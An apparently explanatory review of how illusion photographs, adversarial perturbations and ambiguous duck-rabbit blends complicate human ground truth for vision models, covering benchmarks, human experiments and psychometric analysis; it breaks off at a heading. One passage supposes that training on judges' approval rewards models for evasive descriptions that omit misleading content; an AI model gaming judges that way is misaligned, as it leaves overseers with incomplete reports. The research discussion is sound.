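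A human judge who recognizes a famous illusion knows to measure it. Nothing about the figure with the eleven dots prompted people to check, but their answers were inconsistent. Watanabe and colleagues asked people to count the dot's position from the top and, separately, from the bottom. Two answers that refer to the same dot must add up to 12, but the average sum was 11.01, so people were not picking out one definite dot. Asking a question in two ways can expose an unreliable judge even when nobody knows the right answer, but it can't show that a consistent judge is right. GPT-5 gave compatible answers to Sun and colleagues' opposite questions 92% of the time, but both answers were correct only 61% of the time.

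## Photographs that mislead people at first sight

Measuring pixels can show which of two drawn lines is longer, but not what is true of the scene in a photograph. *IllusionBench+* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) includes a picture of a man who seems about to drink from an enormous beer can. In fact, someone is holding an ordinary can much closer to the camera. Measuring the picture would only support the illusion, because the can really is huge in the picture.

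A camera flattens three dimensions into two, so very different scenes can produce the same image. Finding out which scene was photographed requires somebody who knows it or clues elsewhere in the picture, such as shadows and overlapping objects. These clues often let people work out what is going on when they look again, whereas a drawn illusion persists even after they measure it.

### Using human error to choose the pictures

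In July 2026, Zhao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LVLMs Uncover the Truth Behind Visual Illusions?*, introduced a benchmark called IllusionReasoning. (LVLM is another abbreviation for a vision-language model.) It contains 650 unedited photographs and more than 3,000 questions. The pictures came from web searches for "optical illusions in the real world". Each had notes on what its uploader first thought it showed and what was actually there. The labelling then went as follows:

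1. Three annotators independently report their first impression of the picture.
2. The picture stays in the benchmark only if those impressions match the uploader's original mistake.
3. The annotators check the uploader's account of the facts.
4. They sort the illusion into one of five types by its cause, such as light and shadow or the arrangement of objects, and settle disagreements by majority vote.
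5. A fourth annotator checks the formatting and wording.
6. Annotators write questions about the misleading part of the picture. Others check each question and answer at least twice and remove ambiguous ones.

One of the photographs shows a van with a grey convertible painted on its side. Suppose all three annotators report a convertible at first sight. If their votes decided the label, as in ImageNet, the label would be "convertible". In IllusionReasoning, their reports only determine whether the picture is included. The correct answer to "Is there a real grey convertible?" is still "no", because it comes from the account of the scene. If the annotators had noticed the paint immediately, the picture would have been left out, but the answer would have been the same.

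This method makes the three annotators' own first-impression score meaningless, because it selects only pictures that fooled all three of them. A new group of people would probably do better, since a picture that fools only half of all viewers still has a one in eight chance of fooling all three annotators.

### How the models scored

There are three kinds of questions. Detection questions ask for a yes or no, as with the convertible. Description questions are open-ended and ask about a feature or the picture in general. Reasoning questions give the model both what the picture seems to show and what is really there, and ask what causes the difference.

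With extended reasoning turned off, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 61.4% of all questions correctly, GPT-5.5 59.2%, and the largest version of Qwen3.5, an open model, 57.3%. On the detection questions, Gemini and GPT-5.5 scored roughly 65%, only about 15 points above the 50% expected from guessing.

Zhao and colleagues then turned on extended reasoning for seven models. For five of them, the table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after.

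| Model | Detection | Description | Reasoning about the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.3 → 67.8 | 54.9 → 56.3 | 65.6 → 69.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 64.5 → 68.2 | 51.5 → 54.3 | 62.7 → 66.9 |
| Seed-2.0 | 58.5 → 62.9 | 56.7 → 59.3 | 50.9 → 60.3 |
| Qwen3.5 (397B) | 68.0 → 64.7 | 45.5 → 48.0 | 57.3 → 61.8 |
| Qwen3.6 (35B) | 62.8 → 59.2 | 43.6 → 45.9 | 50.1 → 59.2 |

Extra reasoning raised description scores for every model, by 1.5 to 3.8 points, but its effect on detection was mixed. Four models improved and three, all Qwen models, got worse. Zhao and colleagues call the effect unstable on both tasks, but that description fits only the detection results. The description gains were largest on questions about causes, where the model already has the correct account of the scene and only has to explain why it looks different. Extra reasoning seems to help models explain illusions more than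 notice them.

Low scores could also come from poor vision in general, which is why tests with drawn illusions use control images. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) did something similar for photographs in *MVI-Bench*, making 624 pairs of pictures. Each pair had one misleading picture and a very similar one without the misleading part, and models were asked the same question about both. GPT-5-Chat scored 90% on the normal pictures in the illusion category and 61% on the misleading ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 87% to 55% when the misleading part was a mirror reflection. The misleading parts clearly cause many errors, but the drop is somewhat inflated because Chen and colleagues removed some of the pairs that were easy for two small models.

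*Beyond What Meets the Eye* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, August 2026) tested some newer models on MSIBench, a set of 904 misleading photographs. On open questions without a hint, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 84%, Claude Opus 4.7 68% and GPT-5.5 50%. More reasoning again had mixed effects. GPT-5.5 rose to 58% at medium effort and 57% at the highest setting, while Gemini 3.5 Flash lost about a point.

Gemini 3.5 Flash's large lead should be treated with some caution because a related model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, drafted the correct answers and graded the replies to open questions. People checked and corrected the drafts. Gemini 3.5 Flash also led by 12 points on the true/false questions, which need no grader, so lenient grading can't explain the whole lead. But if both Gemini models misread a picture in the same way and the checkers missed it, Gemini 3.5 Flash would get credit for the error. Stronger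 models have come out since both summer tests, so the scores probably understate what the best models can do now.

MSIBench also shows how such a mistake could matter in practice. In one picture, a mug full of milk looks as if it is upside down, because the surface of the milk resembles the bottom of a mug. When asked to put a straw in the mug, a model planned to turn it over first, which would spill the milk. On 107 planning tasks of this kind, the best model got 64% right.

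### Descriptions that avoid the misleading part

Zhao and colleagues also asked models simply to describe the pictures. They sorted the descriptions by whether they matched the human mistake, the truth or neither. Depending on the model, roughly 30% to 60% matched neither. Most of these left out the misleading part and described less important things. One gave two possible readings without choosing between them.

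For the van, such a description might mention the street and the weather but not the convertible. Judges would find no mistake in it, whether they believed the convertible was real or had noticed the paint. If training rewards answers in which judges find no mistakes, a model does best by avoiding anything that might be misread. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such training could encourage evasive answers, but they didn't train a model to test this. A simpler explanation for some of the omissions is that a general request may not call for singling out one part of the picture.

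Some benchmarks also reward evasion. In IllusionBench+ (called IllusionBench in an earlier version), a language model compares each description with a reference text and gives it 0, 1 or 2 points. Under the grading instructions, omitted information doesn't count as a conflict, so a description of the van that never mentions the convertible could get full marks. IllusionReasoning's detection questions avoid this problem by asking directly about the misleading part, and its graders mark a reply wrong if it reaches no clear conclusion.

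### How reliable are the answers?

The answers in IllusionReasoning depend on the uploader's account, which may be mistaken or invented. The annotators presumably weren't there when the photograph was taken, so they could check only whether the account fits the picture. That would catch a careless description but not a good fake. A second photograph from another angle would be much better evidence. *IllusionVQA* (Shahgir, Sayeed and colleagues, 2024), an earlier benchmark, left out some pictures because it was unclear whether someone had edited them.

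Removing disputed pictures creates a different problem. Zhao and colleagues filtered out ambiguous questions, and Chen and colleagues discarded any item on which reviewers disagreed. This makes scoring fairer, but it leaves only pictures that people can eventually interpret correctly. If a photograph fools everyone permanently, nobody will upload it as an illusion. If one person knows the truth but the annotators can't see it, the annotators will probably reject that person's account. These benchmarks therefore can't show how often people and models share an error that nobody notices, which would be the most serious kind for anyone relying on human judges.

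GPT-4o graded the replies in IllusionReasoning, and its grades matched human grades 99% of the time on a sample of 200. In one of the few disagreements, GPT-4o accepted a right answer with a false explanation, which people rejected. The grading rules are also lenient on questions about causes, because a reply can list several explanations and only one has to match.

A 99% agreement rate is good evidence that GPT-4o can tell whether a reply matches the reference answer, but not that the reference answer is true. If the uploader was wrong about a picture, GPT-4o and the human graders would both mark a correct reply as wrong, and this would count as agreement. The sample of 200 replies is also small, even for checking matches. Two disagreements in 200 are compatible with a true disagreement rate of about 3.5%, which is larger than the 2.2-point gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. Grading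 errors would affect the ranking of these two models only if they favoured one of them, but that possibility is a reason not to read much into the order.

### A glance or a careful look?

Zhao and colleagues report no human accuracy for IllusionReasoning, but other benchmarks do.

| Test | People | Best model in that test |
|---|---|---|
| IllusionVQA, real scenes | 98.4% | 64.1% (GPT-4o) |
| IllusionBench+, real scenes, true/false | 90.0% | 80.8% (GPT-4o) |
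| IllusionBench+, real scenes, multiple choice | 87.1% | 76.2% (GPT-4o) |

The models tested on IllusionVQA are old, but the human scores are still useful. Shahgir and colleagues gave three students multiple-choice questions and let them zoom in. The students took about 15 seconds per question on average, and their majority answer was right on 63 of the 64 questions about photographs of real scenes. On the size and colour illusions, most of which were drawn, it was right only 63% and 61% of the time, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much better.

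The human scores for IllusionBench+ come from two people who answered questions about 200 of its 1,051 images. They were right 92.3% of the time on true/false questions and 89.8% on multiple choice across all image types, compared with 80.6% and 76.8% for GPT-4o on the full set. In *Seeing Is Believing?*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a newer benchmark that mixes photographs with drawn illusions, and report 93.3% for people and 69.2% for the best model, Gemini 3 Pro. They describe the images as misleading at first glance but understandable in the end.

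These gaps depend partly on how each benchmark's pictures were chosen. Shahgir and colleagues removed every picture that GPT-4V could describe correctly, which lowers the scores of GPT-4V and probably of similar models. IllusionReasoning keeps the pictures that fool people, which lowers people's first-impression scores. Neither set shows how often people or models misread ordinary photographs.

At first sight, people may be fooled more often than models, at least by photographs chosen to fool people. After a careful look, they are fooled much less often than the models in these tests. A model's score therefore depends on how the labels were made. If a model reads 60 out of 100 such photographs correctly and makes the usual human mistake on the other 40, it will score 60% against labels from people who looked carefully, but only 40% against labels based on first impressions.

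The careful score is the better baseline for a claim that a model sees better or worse than people. A model can use as much computation on a picture as its settings allow, and being fooled by a painted car for a second doesn't mean a person can't recognise one. The glance score is useful for predicting what hurried annotators will write, and it is the right comparison for tasks that leave no time for a second look. Chen and colleagues describe a car that braked because its vision system took the pictures on a billboard for real objects on the road. The fair comparison for that system is a driver at normal speed, not a student who has 15 seconds and can zoom in.

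However, the careful scores also come from people who knew there was something to find. IllusionVQA told the students that each picture was an illusion and asked them to choose how things truly are. The models' basic prompt included no such warning, and they received pictures shrunk to 512 pixels. The answer options always included the true explanation, which may also have helped the students.

Warnings can help models too. One IllusionBench+ photograph shows a basketball player leaning over the officials' table, with an official's white hair positioned so that it looks like the player's. GPT-4o described a player with white hair. When asked whether the picture contained an illusion, it correctly said that the hair belonged to someone else. On pictures without illusions, asking this question first usually made models' descriptions worse, because they tended to say that there was an illusion.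 In MSIBench, a prompt telling GPT-5.5 to inspect the objects carefully and work out the physical scene before answering raised its average score on open questions from 51% to 71%. Some of the gap between people and models may therefore come from differences in their instructions.

Neither IllusionVQA nor IllusionBench+ tested people who had plenty of time but no warning. People who review a model's work and have no reason to doubt the picture are often in this situation. Their accuracy would probably fall between the two baselines, depending on how often something in the picture made them look again.

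## Adversarial images that fool people as well as networks

Adversarial images are altered to mislead networks. They normally keep the original images' labels, on the assumption that the changes don't mislead people. Three experiments have found changes that do affect people, and the largest effects make it hard to say what the correct label is.

### How a bounded perturbation works

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255. A *perturbation* is a set of amounts to add to or subtract from these values. Attackers usually limit the perturbation, most often by setting a maximum change, ε (epsilon), for any single value. With ε = 8, a red value of 100 can become anything from 92 to 108.

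To make a network answer "cat" for a picture of a dog, the attacker looks for the altered image X′ that minimises

−log P(cat | X′), with no value of X′ more than ε away from the original.

P(cat | X′) is the probability that the network assigns to "cat" for the altered image X′. The attacker calculates how a tiny change in each pixel value would affect that probability, then shifts all the values slightly in the direction that raises it. The attacker repeats this many times. This requires access to the network's internals, and nobody has that kind of access to a brain. But an image made for one network often misleads other networks, so it might mislead people too.

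Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested whether adversarial images can fool people as well as networks in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. An altered photograph is no longer strictly a picture of any real scene, so they first had to decide what would count as a mistake. They used the label that people gave the unaltered photograph and assumed that a small perturbation can't change the true class. Defining an adversarial image as one on which a model disagrees with human judgement, as some people do, would rule out adversarial images that fool humans.

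### People in a hurry

Elsayed and colleagues designed each perturbation to mislead ten networks at once. They added a layer in front of each network to blur the picture towards its edges, as the human eye does, so that the attack couldn't rely on details that people never see. The photographs showed dogs, cats, spiders, snakes, broccoli or cabbages. With ε = 32, the changes were large enough to notice on a screen.

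The 38 participants sorted pictures into one of two classes, such as cat or dog. Each picture appeared for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of random patterns that interrupted visual processing. People make some mistakes at this speed even with unaltered pictures, which makes a small effect from adversarial changes easier to measure.

Any added noise makes a picture harder to recognise, so a higher error rate on the altered pictures wouldn't prove much by itself. As a control, Elsayed and colleagues also added each perturbation to the same photograph upside down. The flipped version contains the same amount of noise but no longer lines up with the picture. On two networks that weren't used to design the attack, the normal perturbations succeeded 57% to 89% of the time, while the flipped ones changed fewer than 1.5% of answers.

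People also made more mistakes with the normal perturbations than with the flipped ones. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) appears to report the same data and puts the difference at 4 to 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval).

They also point out a weakness in this control. Flipping a perturbation moves it to different parts of the picture, so the normal version might cover a cat's ears while the flipped version covers the carpet. People could then make more errors on the normal version only because the useful parts are harder to see.

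Another condition in the 2018 experiment deals with this better, because both available answers were wrong. For example, people might see an airplane with a perturbation towards "dog" and have to choose between "dog" and "cat". If the perturbation only added noise that hid parts of the airplane, people should choose each answer equally often. Instead, they chose the targeted class more than half the time in all three groups of pictures. The perturbation had pushed them towards the same wrong answer that the networks gave.

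People did not reliably hesitate when an adversarial picture was influencing them. They tended to take longer over adversarial pictures when the correct answer was one of the choices, but only two of the comparisons were statistically significant. When both choices were wrong, the bias was clear in quick responses but not significant in slow ones.

### Unlimited time and smaller changes

Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit and used much smaller perturbations, with ε between 2 and 16. Changes this small wouldn't make anyone mistake an omelette for a cat, so they showed people two altered versions of the same photograph side by side and asked which looked more like a cat, rather than asking what the photograph showed.

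They ran this test in three ways, each with nearly 400 participants:

| Pair of images | Average bias towards the networks' answer | Possible alternative explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A cat made more cat-like for networks, and the same cat made less so | 3 to 5 points above 50% | One version may just look sharper |
| A picture of something else perturbed towards "cat", and the same picture with that perturbation mirrored | 5 to 7 points | One version may look more distorted |
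| A picture perturbed towards "cat", and the same picture perturbed towards "truck" | 5 to 7 points | People may interpret an odd question differently |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, and the classes varied between groups of participants. The last version is the most convincing because people were asked both questions about the same pair, and they tended to pick one image as more like a cat and the other as more like a truck. If they had just preferred the sharper or less distorted image, they would have picked the same one both times.

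Even a perturbation of at most 2 levels out of 255 had a measurable effect on people. In the last version of the test, they chose the image it favoured 52% of the time, while a network that was not used to create the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time. People and networks therefore respond to some of the same faint patterns, but networks respond much more strongly.

These human choices are not errors, because neither omelette is a cat and no fact about the world makes one more cat-like. When people classified single images, they made relatively few mistakes even at ε = 16, so ordinary labels for these pictures would be reliable. The effect would matter more for a dataset built from comparisons. If 1,000 people each independently had a 52% chance of choosing one image, the majority would choose it about 90% of the time, compared with 54% for five people.

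Veerabadran and colleagues also compared convolutional networks, which process an image through small neighbourhoods, with self-attention networks, which can relate distant parts of it directly. When people had to choose which of two images, one perturbed using each kind of network, was closer to the target class, they more often picked the self-attention version. Those perturbations followed the edges of objects more closely, and people's preferences were weakly correlated with edge strength.

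### Perturbations that change most people's answers

*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) reports much larger effects. The study used networks that had gone through *adversarial training*, in which developers perturb the training pictures to mislead the network and train it to give the original label anyway. These networks ignore many of the faint patterns that mislead ordinary ones. To change their answers, an attacker has to alter the picture in other ways, and the results often look meaningful to people.

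Gaziv and colleagues showed each image for 200 milliseconds and asked people to choose among nine categories, including dog, frog, bird and crab. In one experiment, the perturbation only had to move the network away from the original category, and about 90% of people's answers no longer matched that category. Perturbations of the same size from an ordinary network had very little effect on people's answers.

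In another experiment, the perturbation was designed to target a particular category. People chose that category 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Blending in part of a real photograph of the target category, under the same limit on the size of the perturbation, had no such effect.

The limit here applied to the whole image and not to each value separately. Gaziv and colleagues rescaled the colour values to run from 0 to 1 and measured the distance between two images as

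distance = √(sum of the squared changes in all the values).

Each altered image could be at a distance of up to 30 from its original. Two ordinary ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart, and people's answers had stayed stable under *random* changes of up to 30. By this measure, the altered images were close to their originals.

Adversarial training likely explains why the effect was so much larger than in 2018, since images made with the ordinary network in the 2023 experiment had little effect on people under the same limit. The size of the changes alone doesn't explain the difference. In an image with the same number of pixels, changing every value by the 32 levels that Elsayed and colleagues allowed would give a distance of about 49.

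The brief display wasn't essential either, since the disruption was about the same for viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds. Results for individual pictures call for some caution because some pictures had only two human raters. The 90% and 60% figures are averages over many images, adjusted for people who seemed to be clicking at random.

### How often do people choose the network's label?

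Before these results, psychologists had disagreed about whether people and networks see anything in common in adversarial images. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, used several kinds, including abstract patterns that a network confidently labels as familiar objects. These patterns have no original class, so error consistency can't apply to them, but researchers can measure whether people would pick the network's label.

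In their first experiment, 200 people saw 48 such patterns and guessed which of two labels a machine had chosen. They were right 74% of the time, against 50% by chance. In a harder version, people chose from all 48 labels, and 88% of them matched the machine more often than chance would predict. When another group was simply asked "What is this?", 90% did so. Zhou and Firestone concluded that human intuition is a surprisingly good guide to machine errors.

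Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and objected to how the original study counted agreement. Someone who guesses at random among 48 labels for each of 48 pictures can expect one match with the network. The original method counted a person with two matches as agreeing with the network, just like a person with 48, and also counted half of those with exactly one match. By that standard, about 45% of participants guessing at random would count as agreeing with the network.

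Agreement with the network looks much lower when measured by answers instead of by people. On average, people chose the network's label for about 10% of the pictures, compared with 2% expected by chance. None of the 335 participants in the two 48-label experiments matched the network on even half of the pictures.

Dujmović and colleagues then tested where the remaining agreement came from. The network labelled one pattern, a glowing orange curve, "volcano". That is a sensible guess for a person if the other options are unrelated objects, but much less obvious if they are "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which could all have a similar orange curve. Across ten patterns, agreement between people and the network was 49.8% with random alternatives but only 28.5% with competing alternatives like these, where chance was 25%. The network had chosen its label with over 99% confidence from a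 list of 1,000 that included all the competing labels.

The researchers chose competing labels that looked plausible, so the 28.5% figure comes from a deliberately hard test. Still, their way of counting is better for judging a benchmark, where each wrong label affects the score. Agreement of 10% is clearly above chance but would produce few shared errors. Even patterns that misled at least nine out of ten networks in the same way did not convince people.

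However, all those networks had ordinary training. Gaziv and colleagues also found that an ordinary network couldn't steer people towards a chosen category, while some adversarially trained ones could. We can therefore learn little from the older dispute about how often people would share the errors of a network that is harder to fool.

### Did people misread the image, or did its class change?

Suppose a perturbation to a photograph of a dog makes most people say "frog" when they see it. Have they made a mistake, or is "frog" now the right label?

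Elsayed and colleagues considered whether their altered pictures had really changed class. They concluded that the pictures hadn't, and that the hurried viewers were wrong, because people with no time limit generally still see the original class. Their evidence for this was fairly thin. They invited readers to look at the examples and surveyed 13 people by email about a picture of a spider that was often mistaken for a snake.

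A later test mostly supports them. Veerabadran and colleagues gave 50 people unlimited time to decide whether altered images showed cats or dogs. The error rate was 13.5% with adversarial perturbations and 8.9% with control perturbations. Most answers matched the original label, but the extra time didn't remove the effect completely.

This approach fails if careful viewers change their answers too. Elsayed and colleagues wrote that fooling people without a time limit would require "a better ground truth signal than visual labeling by humans". The perturbations in the 2023 study come close to that situation. Showing the images for 800 milliseconds barely reduced the disruption, although that is long enough for most people to recognise an ordinary animal. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, say that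 people may be unable to work out the original category of such images even with extra time.

If the correct label is whatever careful viewers see, then an image they see as a frog is correctly labeled "frog", and by definition no image can fool them. Keeping the original label avoids this, but it makes about 90% of the human answers in Gaziv and colleagues' first experiment wrong. Gaziv and colleagues score against the original label, though they put "errors" in quotation marks.

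The argument that an image should keep its label because it has hardly changed needs more than a small distance to support it. A distance of 30 allows the squared changes to add up to 900, which is enough to change 10,000 colour values by 0.3 each, or about 3,300 pixels in all three colours. In a picture 224 pixels wide, a person could use those pixels to draw the outline of a frog in a clearly visible line four pixels thick and more than 800 pixels long. Random noise of the same total size is spread over the whole picture and forms no outline, so people's resistance to it doesn't show that *every* change of that size preserves the class.

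In another of Gaziv's experiments, perturbations applied to random noise instead of a photograph led people to choose the target category 70% of the time, although the method often failed to produce convincing images for some categories. Noise has no original class to overlook, so people who answered "dog" were apparently responding to dog-like features that the perturbation had added. If the same kind of perturbation adds such features to a photograph of a frog, it seems odd to call "dog" simply a misreading.

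On the other hand, people had to pick one of nine categories and couldn't answer "a frog edited to look like a dog". With more time and a free choice of words, many might have said that. The picture would then be more like the van with a convertible painted on its side, where a careful look reveals both the misleading appearance and its cause. It might also have two valid readings. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities from a complete change of class.

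Other researchers treat a new human majority as a change of class by definition. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) compares a model with an "oracle", which could be a human decision-maker, and distinguishes two failures. The model's answer can change when the oracle's does not, or stay the same when the oracle's changes. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) makes small alterations to images to produce the second failure, and counts an altered image as successful if at least about 70% of human labelers agree on a new label. Under this rule, a model that still answers "dog" for the altered dog is wrong, but it would be correct under the scoring that Gaziv and colleagues used, which keeps the original label.

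The choice of label also affects training, because the human and original labels can train a network to classify the same image differently. For *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023), researchers had ten people relabel 500 such images and used the most common answer for each as the human label. They then trained networks with either these labels or the original ones.

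Much of the disagreement goes away if the question specifies whether it is about the object photographed or the image's current appearance. The answer to "What was in front of the camera?" is still "dog", however many people say "frog". For "What does this image look like now?", the best source is probably the majority answer of people who look carefully. An investigator who receives an altered photograph as evidence needs the first answer, while someone searching a picture library for frogs needs the second. Only the second question makes sense for images that began as noise.

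Only someone who has kept the original or knows where it came from can give the first answer. Asking more people to look at the altered file won't recover it. Researchers could also get a ground truth that doesn't depend on human sight by asking a question with a measurable answer, such as which of two drawn lines is longer. They could measure the lines again after the perturbation to check whether the correct answer had changed. None of the three experiments with people used questions like that.

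Benchmarks for adversarial robustness already include images that fool people as well as networks. Bartoldson and colleagues studied the small photographs of CIFAR-10, with pixel values changed by up to 8 levels out of 255. Their best model correctly classified 74% of the attacked images, and they predicted that larger models and more data would eventually raise this to about 90%. In a small human evaluation, people also agreed with the original labels only about 90% of the time. In the remaining tenth or so, the attack had changed the images so that the labels no longer fitted, including a "horse" that people no longer recognised as one.

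A model that saw exactly as people do would score about 90% on this test, and the remaining 10% would look like room for improvement. To score higher, a model would have to give answers that people reject. Doing so would be impressive if the aim is to recover what the original photo showed, but a fault if the aim is to label the image as it now looks. Bartoldson and colleagues take the second view and want attacks to produce only images that still fit their labels. This would make the benchmark fairer to models with human-like sight, but it would also remove the cases in which people and models might share an error.

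### What human raters can check

Some attacks have no limit on pixel changes at all. They recolour a wall, alter a texture or use an image generator to redraw part of the scene, and their designers often claim that people won't notice. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, developed a standard way to test such claims. By their definition, an altered image must meet three conditions to count as a successful example:

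1. The most common human label is the same before and after the change.
2. The model gave that label to the original but gives a different one to the altered image.
3. On average, people rate altered images as about equally unmodified as real ones.

The study tested the third condition on six attacks with 346 participants. After checks for colour vision, comprehension and attention, each person rated 50 real and 50 altered images from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). An attack would pass if the average ratings of its images and the real ones were demonstrably within 0.2 of each other. This is stricter than requiring only that the study find no difference, which could happen because it had too few participants.

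| Attack | Share of attempts that fooled the network | People's rating of altered images | People's rating of real images | GPT-4o's rating of altered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | 14% | −1.06 | 0.92 | −0.91 |
| cAdv | 31% | −1.67 | 0.92 | −1.41 |
| Natural Color Fool | 92% | −1.69 | 1.03 | −1.50 |
| DiffAttack | 45% | −1.39 | 1.00 | −1.51 |
| AdvPP | 8% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| ACA | 43% | −1.16 | 0.72 | −0.63 |

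None of the attacks went unnoticed. Even for AdvPP, the hardest to spot, the gap between real and altered images was 1.1 points. The most effective attack on the network was also the most obvious to people. The network had been adversarially trained, so the attacks may have needed more visible changes than they would against an ordinary network.

GPT-4o rated the same kinds of images for a small fraction of the cost. It did well on four attacks, but on average it rated AdvPP's images as more likely real than modified and flagged only 29% of them as modified. Using it in place of people would have made AdvPP, the best attack, look far more successful than it was.

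These ratings are good evidence that people can tell altered images from real ones when they are looking for alterations. Participants had read a description of common edits, practised on examples and knew that some of the pictures were modified. The ratings are weaker evidence about people with no reason to suspect alterations, who would probably notice less.

The ratings also don't test the first condition, because nobody asked the participants what the images showed. This matters most for ACA, which Fazlija and colleagues describe as producing entirely new images that only vaguely resemble the originals. Some of these images may no longer show the original object clearly. Whether a person notices an edit also doesn't determine whether they name the right object.

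Asking for a label as well as a rating would fill this gap, but it still wouldn't show whether the human label is correct. If an alteration leads both the model and most people to label an image "frog", the image fails the first condition and is excluded. The definition is therefore reasonable for finding errors that only machines make, but a collection of images that all meet it can't show how often machines and people make the same error.

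Ratings of whether an image looks modified could be more useful as a warning. If reviewers label a picture "frog" but also say it looks edited, there is reason to look for the original. The SCOOTER method could test whether people notice anything wrong with images like those from the 2023 experiment. The answer would matter a good deal for human oversight, because people would have no reason to check an altered image that changes their answers but looks natural.

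### Current vision-language models

Small perturbations still affect newer models. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar, September 2026) reports tests of Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model with public weights, on pictures in which no pixel value had changed by more than 4 levels out of 255. For 38% of them, the model's output named an object that wasn't in the original picture, confirmed that it was there and denied that the real one was. With a limit of 16 levels, the figure rose to 72%. The attack required access to the model's internals, and the researchers didn't require it to survive compression or resizing, so these rates don't apply directly to everyday use.

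They tested no people. Changes of 2 to 16 levels had little effect on the participants in 2023, so most people would probably still recognise the original object at 4 levels, although the 2023 perturbations came from different networks. If so, human judges don't share these errors, and a judge who looks at the picture should catch them. A judge who reads only the model's description may miss them, because the description can be coherent and confident but about the wrong object.

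Evaluation is harder when altering a picture changes both the model's answer and most people's. The experiments with people used perturbations made with image classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of categories. These experiments therefore don't show how often current vision-language models would agree with the human majority on such pictures. High agreement would also be hard to interpret, because the models could be sharing a human error, or both the models and people could be correctly describing what the altered image now looks like.

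## Images with two valid readings

Answers about the altered animal photographs could be checked against what the camera had originally photographed. That check is impossible for the duck-rabbit, a drawing that the psychologist Joseph Jastrow popularised in 1899, in which the same two shapes are a duck's bill or a rabbit's ears. If 60% of annotators answer "duck" and a benchmark keeps only the most common answer, it marks the equally valid "rabbit" wrong.

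Psychologists call an image with two valid readings, such as the duck-rabbit drawing, *bistable* because a viewer sees only one reading at a time. Since both readings are valid, researchers can't score people or models on the accuracy of their choice, but they can compare how much more like a duck or a rabbit the drawing must look before their answers change.

### Where the answer changes from duck to rabbit

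Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, made pictures that change gradually from duck to rabbit. An image generator first converts its text prompt into a long list of numbers, using a network called CLIP that learned to match pictures with captions. Hu and colleagues took the lists for "a duck" and "a rabbit" and mixed them:

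mixture = (1 − α) × duck + α × rabbit

The generator draws a duck at α = 0 and a rabbit at α = 1. The 300 pictures cover every combination of five values of α from 0.3 to 0.7, six settings for how closely the generator follows the text (the *guidance scale*), and ten random starting points.

Nineteen people saw each picture for half a second and had to choose "duck" or "rabbit". Eight image classifiers trained on ImageNet judged the same pictures. ImageNet has two duck categories and three rabbit categories, so the researchers averaged the probabilities within each group and worked out rabbit's share of the total. To imitate 19 participants for each classifier, they drew "duck" or "rabbit" at random, using that share as the probability of "rabbit".

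A *psychometric curve* shows how the share of "rabbit" answers rises with α. Leaving aside a small correction for careless answers, the curve is

P(rabbit) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(α − PSE)))

The PSE, or point of subjective equality, is the value of α at which both answers are equally likely. *Bias* is PSE − 0.5. A negative bias means the observer starts to favour "rabbit" while the mixture is still more than half duck. *Sensitivity* is the slope of the curve at the PSE, which equals β/4.

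At a guidance scale of 7.5, people had an average bias of −0.020 and a sensitivity of 6.37. ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, had −0.081 and 7.92. The PSE is therefore 0.48 for people and 0.419 for ResNet-50, and β is about 25.5 and 31.7. For a picture at α = 0.45, the curves give

- people: 1 / (1 + e^(25.5 × 0.03)) ≈ 32% "rabbit"
- ResNet-50: 1 / (1 + e^(−31.7 × 0.031)) ≈ 73% "rabbit"

A benchmark labeled by majority vote would record "duck" and usually mark ResNet-50 wrong. ResNet-50 disagrees with people because it switches between "duck" and "rabbit" at a different point, not because its curve is steeper. If it had the same point of subjective equality (PSE) as people, it would answer "rabbit" only about 28% of the time.

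People leaned slightly towards "rabbit" at every guidance scale, with biases between −0.006 and −0.031. All eight classifiers leaned further, with biases between −0.036 and −0.138, and all except AlexNet, the oldest, also switched more sharply than people at every setting. When Hu and colleagues repeated the experiment with elephants and rabbits, people were again closer to the midpoint than most classifiers. The classifiers' biases were smaller than in the first experiment, however, and AlexNet leaned towards "elephant".

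People don't necessarily see these pictures more correctly than classifiers do. The midpoint is halfway between two lists of numbers inside CLIP, and the picture generated from it may not be half duck in any other sense. A different text model or image generator might put the midpoint elsewhere. The gap between people and classifiers is a more solid finding because both judged the same pictures, so it doesn't depend on the midpoint.

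Even that gap may have a mundane explanation. ImageNet's two duck categories are "drake" and "red-breasted merganser", so a picture that looks like some other duck may get a low duck probability. In a separate check, the classifiers recognised nearly all of the pure ducks and rabbits, but that doesn't rule out the problem for the blends. The sharper switching could also come from how the classifiers' answers were simulated, since more extreme probabilities produce a steeper curve. Oddly, many of the published confidence intervals for sensitivity exclude their own estimates, including the two estimates used above.

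A blend also differs from the classic duck-rabbit drawing, which is both a complete duck and a complete rabbit. A half-and-half mixture may just look like a strange animal. The participants couldn't answer "both" or "neither", so their answers don't show whether they saw both readings or neither.

### Vision-language models and bistable figures

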